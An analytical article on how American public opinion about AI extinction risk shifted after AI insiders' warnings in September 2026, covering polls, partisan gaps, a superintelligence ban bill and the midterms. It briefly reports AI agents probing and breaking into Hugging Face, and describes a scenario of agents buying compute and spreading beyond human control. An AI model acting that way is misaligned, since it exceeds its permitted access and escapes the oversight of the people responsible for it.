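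The change took place at some point over three years, and its timing matters more than its size. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them should add nearly five points to the national figure. That figure was 46% and 43% in the two 2023 polls and 45% in spring 2026, so the rise is hard to see there. Either some other group, such as moderates, had become less concerned by then, or much of the liberals' rise came between spring and mid-September. Public warnings could explain a rise after spring, but so could several other events that summer.

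Two more YouGov headlines point towards rising worry. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll conducted for the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after a week of warnings. The rises may well be real, and YouGov is more likely than most pollsters to have earlier answers for comparison. But worry about AI's impact includes worry about jobs, fake videos and much else, so it doesn't measure belief in extinction.

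### Everything else that happened

Even a perfect pair of questions could not have isolated the effect of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, because there was so much other AI news at the same time. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI, and industry leaders including Jensen Huang of Nvidia began to say openly that AGI had arrived. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

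Others had already issued warnings that month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay published two days before Coxon's thread that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks outside human control. Both men are more senior than Coxon, and Axios gave their essays as much attention as his resignation.

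New details also kept the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the news. On the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Quinnipiac University introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which sounds more like a reference to the break-in than to a probability of extinction. In Engagious's focus groups, an account of the break-in had persuaded people where executives' warnings had not.

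These events were also connected. Coxon and his colleagues may have spoken out because the technology was improving so quickly, and the same improvements may have frightened the public directly. In that case, opinion would have shifted after the warnings even if nobody had read them. A comparison with a country where the posts got little coverage might help separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology, but GPT-6 Astra was news nearly everywhere.

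The September polls measured opinion at a time when an unusually large share of the public had heard the case for concern. Even so, 52% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

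### Whom people believed

The effect of disclosure on public opinion may depend on trust in the people who run AI companies, and most Americans have little or none. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% of respondents said they had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all.

Yet in Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. If both polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans must think the warnings are sincere but not trust the people giving them. This is reasonable, since someone can believe that a chief executive is frightened and still doubt that he will put safety ahead of revenue.

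This combination also makes a strong case for outside supervision, which may help explain why so many people want it. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute had found similar support in June with a question that mentioned no drawbacks, so support stayed high even when Quinnipiac named one. But slower development is a mild drawback for the 64% who already think AI is developing too fast.

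While 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk, only about half thought the executives were sincere. At least one adult in eight therefore saw a risk without being convinced that the warnings were genuine. Their concern may instead have come from the news, films or their own experience of AI.

All of these questions were about company leaders. No pollster seems to have asked whether people believed Coxon, who had just given up his job, or Hubinger, who criticised his employer's readiness while still working there. Both had less to gain than a chief executive from exaggerating, and it would be useful to know whether the public sees a difference.

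### A wider gap between the parties

In 2023 concern about extinction hardly divided Americans by party. By autumn 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question for which pollsters published both figures:

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Support a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Published 9 September | 72% | 63% | 9 |
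| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause AI development | 13–15 September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Put safety before innovation | 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI risks are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Published 8 October | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The two results from 13 to 15 September compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump. YouGov supplied the figures for early 2026. The question about safety and innovation comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

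The gap between the parties was already nine points in early 2026, before Trump called extinction fears a hoax, and it was about the same in a poll that came out the day after Coxon's thread. Trump may still have influenced Republicans, since people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support, and he dismissed the warnings just as many voters were first hearing about them in detail. But the larger gaps in late September and October came from polls that asked different questions, so they don't show that the parties moved further apart.

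The table may also make Republicans look less worried than they are. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they were as likely as Harris voters to think this almost certain. Most Republicans supported the bill to ban superintelligence and preferred safety to innovation. More Trump voters favoured a pause than carrying on (44% to 40%), despite the president's view.

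*Trump and AI* found in September that 19% of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% disapproved. AP-NORC put disapproval at 67% three weeks later, but the increase from 52% may not reflect a steep decline in his ratings, because so many people in the September poll were not sure. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported an analysis by CNN's Harry Enten that found the president deeply out of step with voters.

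It's hard to say how much of this disapproval had to do with extinction. In the same September poll, 95% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's overall job performance, so many would probably have disapproved of any AI policy he adopted. Republicans' answers are more informative. While 77% approved of his overall performance, only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure, so either side could still persuade many Republicans.

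### Congress and the midterms

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it. The bill would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist shutdown. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules. Its penalties are modeled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

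The warnings did give the bill's supporters a new argument. Sanders wrote that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", and called for federal intervention. He and Casar formally unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, while the subject was still prominent. It has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

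Amodei also moved from an appeal to a legislative proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed the general pause that 48% of respondents told Politico they wanted. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Executives who warn of extinction faced the same accusation in 2023, that they want rules which would protect their own companies.

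In the midterm campaigns, the most visible AI issue was data centres. Solid majorities of voters in every party objected to having one built near them. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination in Michigan's 7th congressional district in August partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. After Coxon's thread, he began to talk about catastrophe as well. He said that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI that wrecked the economy was too great a risk, and he wanted a pause on both new models and data centres. The warnings gave candidates like him a second reason to oppose data centres, which was already a popular position.

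Voters who cared about extinction risk had no obvious way to vote on it. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Republican leaders mostly resisted a slowdown, but Democrats had not made one their policy either. Before the warnings, only 6% of voters had ranked AI among their two most important issues. Pollsters would have to repeat that question to find out whether the share changed after the warnings.

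### Whether concern lasted

SmarterArticles argued in October that the warnings had changed what people said but not what they did. That may be true, but most of its evidence predates the warnings. It cited a march of 300 people through London in February and a Gallup survey from March in which AI was not among 16 national worries. Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not pick AI. In October, a small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, but nobody seems to have counted letters to Congress, donations or new members of campaign groups before and after 8 September.

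Quinnipiac published its poll results three weeks after Coxon's thread, and AP-NORC published its results a month after it. Both found widespread unease, but they asked different questions from Politico, so the results don't show whether concern grew or faded between the polls. No pollster seems to have published a comparable national result on extinction in November or December.

YouGov could check whether concern has risen since spring 2026 by asking again how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In the spring, 45% said they were concerned. A typical poll in that series has a margin of error of about four points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls nearly six points. Concern would therefore have to reach about 51% to show a clear rise. To show that the September warnings caused it, YouGov would also have needed to ask the question in the first week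 of that month.
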